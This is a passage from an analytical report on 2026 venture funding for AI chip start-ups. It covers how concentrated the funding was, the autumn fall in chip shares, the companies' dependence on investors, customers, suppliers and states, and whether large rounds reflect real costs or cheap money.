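| AI companies | Almost two thirds of money | Worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Crunchbase |
| Rounds of $100m or more | 87.5% of money | United States, first half of 2026 | PitchBook-NVCA |
| Rounds of $1bn or more | About a third of money | Worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | Crunchbase |

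Carta counts companies that use its software, and they raised $30.4 billion in the first quarter. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) counted about $267 billion raised in the United States that quarter, of which $195.6 billion went to five companies. PitchBook also defines AI broadly enough to include the payments company Stripe and the personnel software company Rippling, which makes AI's share look larger than most readers would expect.

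AI's share has since fallen a little. *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026) gives a total of $515.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which AI companies received roughly 69%. The result is approximate because PitchBook revises earlier quarters. The share fell because the third quarter had no rounds like those OpenAI and Anthropic raised earlier in the year, so the drop does not mean that investors had lost interest in chips.

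The record totals are a poor measure of how easily an ordinary start-up can raise money. American rounds below $100 million brought in $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly the same pace as in 2025, when they brought in about $106 billion over the whole year. The total for all rounds rose sharply over the same period. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of deals worldwide fell 23%. The accounting firm KPMG also found that billions went into a small number of AI rounds in the third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

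Hardware companies on Carta raised $14.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $8.6 billion a year earlier, according to Carta's *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* (2026). By the end of September the total was $34 billion, according to Carta's *Data Desk*. Some of that apparent jump comes from rounds that Carta had not yet recorded in July, and the category includes much more than AI chips.

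The averages therefore matter less to an AI chip company than whether it belongs to the group investors favour. FuriosaAI and Tenstorrent could raise large rounds because investors saw them as serious competitors to Nvidia. Rain needed the same type of round, but the 2025 market did not help it, even though funding was strong on average.

### The fall in chip shares and private rounds

Stock market investors became willing to pay much less for chip companies in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and fell again in early December.

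A fall of that size could lower private valuations considerably. In the three-stage chip project described earlier, a 25% cut in the final payoff reduced the company's value before its second round by 31%. The value fell by more than the payoff because the company's remaining costs stayed the same.

Private rounds do not yet show a fall like this. American start-ups raised $20.83 billion in October, 25% less than in September but 71% more than a year earlier, according to AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026). Four rounds of at least $1 billion made up 26% of October's total, averaging about $1.4 billion each. Five fewer rounds of that size would account for the drop since September, so one month's total is weak evidence of a change in the market.

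Prices also held up. Fractile announced its $7 billion valuation in November, and Thinking Machines was reportedly asking for the same $40 billion as before the fall. The clearest sign of weaker demand is that OpenAI had reportedly raised little more than a third of what it sought.

It is too early to conclude that private companies are immune. Investors usually agree on a price weeks or months before a company announces a round, so some deals announced in the autumn reflect share prices from the summer. Most companies also did not need to raise money in October or November. If a typical company raises every 18 months, only one in nine would have set a new price in those two months.

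Companies that recently raised at very high prices have the most to lose. Before the shares fell, PitchBook-NVCA warned that such companies would need to grow fast or risk a down round next time. Etched and Fractile may also need more money before they can show investors much revenue.

### Dependence on investors, customers, suppliers and states

A company that needs such large sums usually relies on a few organisations, whose power over it depends on what they can withhold.

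| Dependence on | Example | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead investor | Disruptive at Groq | Refuse to join a round, or ask for a lower price | Led the August round while its chief executive was Groq's executive chairman |
| One customer | OpenAI at Cerebras | Cancel if Cerebras is late, and in some cases recall its $1bn loan | Obtained rights to about 13% of the company and limits on sales to its competitors |
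| One supplier | TSMC at Cerebras | Give scarce manufacturing capacity to larger customers | No publicly known refusal |
| A state | The United States at Cerebras | Restrict foreign investment | Reviewed G42's stake, which delayed the listing |

A lead investor has the most power before a round closes, especially if the company is short of cash. Disruptive seems to have used its position at Groq mainly to support the company, since it also guaranteed the June round.

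A large customer can keep its power over a hardware company for years, because the company has to keep delivering. OpenAI did not have to demand anything from Rain, because its letter of intent was not binding and it could wait.

Supplier power is harder to see from outside. If TSMC gives a start-up a later production date, the public may learn only that a chip is late. Nvidia supplies both Groq and Thinking Machines and has invested in them or plans to, so it has some interest in their survival.

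A government can affect a company without investing in it or buying from it. The US government reviewed and approved G42's stake in Cerebras, but SiliconANGLE reported in January 2026 that G42 no longer appeared among Cerebras's investors. Groq's dependence on a state was more ordinary, because Saudi Arabia was a large customer.

FuriosaAI may be the chip company most closely tied to one country. South Korea's National Growth Fund and the American firm Infinitum Partners together provided $280 million, or 45% of its latest round. South Korea's export-import bank also took part, making its first direct investment in a start-up. All of FuriosaAI's confirmed deployments are with Korean companies, including LG and Samsung SDS. The conditions of the state's investment are not public. State support helps FuriosaAI while it expands, but a change in Korean policy could affect its funding and sales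 at the same time.

Relying on one organisation in two roles is riskier than relying on two organisations. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing its main investor and a 10% chance of losing its main customer. The chance of losing both is 1% if the losses are unrelated, but it could be as high as 10% if the investor and customer are the same organisation. Cerebras had this problem with G42, which was a customer and shareholder, and has it again with OpenAI, a customer and lender.

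These overlapping roles are common in AI. Huxiu reports that corporate investors account for 87.9% of the value of American AI deals, and that Nvidia alone put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. The 87.9% probably includes the full value of every round that a corporation joined, which would greatly overstate how much corporations paid. Huxiu's other numbers also need checking, because it reports that SpaceX raised $8.6 billion in its stock market listing, while J.P. Morgan's figure is $75 billion.

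### Real costs or cheap money

One of two common explanations for the size of AI rounds is that the work is expensive. New Market Pitch attributes chip companies' large rounds to the cost of tape-outs, packaging, software and installing machines for customers. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) make a similar argument about AI labs in *Public to Private Equity in the United States*. They write that young companies had come to need less capital than earlier generations did, but that generative AI has reversed this, and labs with fast-growing sales still spend far more cash than they take in.

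The other explanation is that investors have too much money and compete to spend it. PitchBook-NVCA gives some support to this view, finding that high prices at the top of the market can intensify competition to invest in the most sought-after AI companies. Nisha Dua of the venture firm BBG Ventures, interviewed in the same publication, calls the fear of missing out "a weakness in this market".

Cheap money, in the sense of low interest rates, explains the valuations of 2020 and 2021 much better than those of 2026. Mauboussin and Callahan report that the real yield on ten-year American government bonds, which is the return after expected inflation, rose from about –1.0% in late 2021 to 2.4% in August 2026. That increase makes a payoff five years away worth about 15% less today. But the median valuation, before the new money is added, of American companies at Series D or later has more than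 doubled since 2021. Huxiu counts 27 rounds of at least $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

Graphcore's last funding round and SambaNova's Series D both came when interest rates were near their lowest. Low rates may have contributed to the valuations in those rounds, which neither company could match when it next sold shares or was sold.

Costs explain how much a company raises well, but they explain its valuation poorly. In Hellmann and Thiele's model, higher costs alone would lead to larger rounds at lower valuations. In 2026, large rounds came with record valuations, so investors must also have expected larger payoffs or accepted lower returns. At Series D and later, the median AI company was valued at $4.25 billion before new money, compared with $644 million for the median non-AI company.

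SambaNova is a useful test because its two rounds were so close together. In July 2026 investors paid about three times as much as in February, for a stake half the size. The company's costs may have risen as it prepared to produce a new chip, which could explain why it wanted more money but not why investors accepted the higher price.

Headline amounts can also exaggerate how much new money a company receives. PitchBook-NVCA reports that $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round came from earlier commitments, and that investors pay for many of the largest rounds in tranches, so some of the money comes later.

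If chip shares stay low, the next funding rounds should make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Companies with unavoidable costs would still have to raise large amounts, but at lower valuations. If companies manage with much smaller rounds, they were probably raising what investors offered rather than what the work required.
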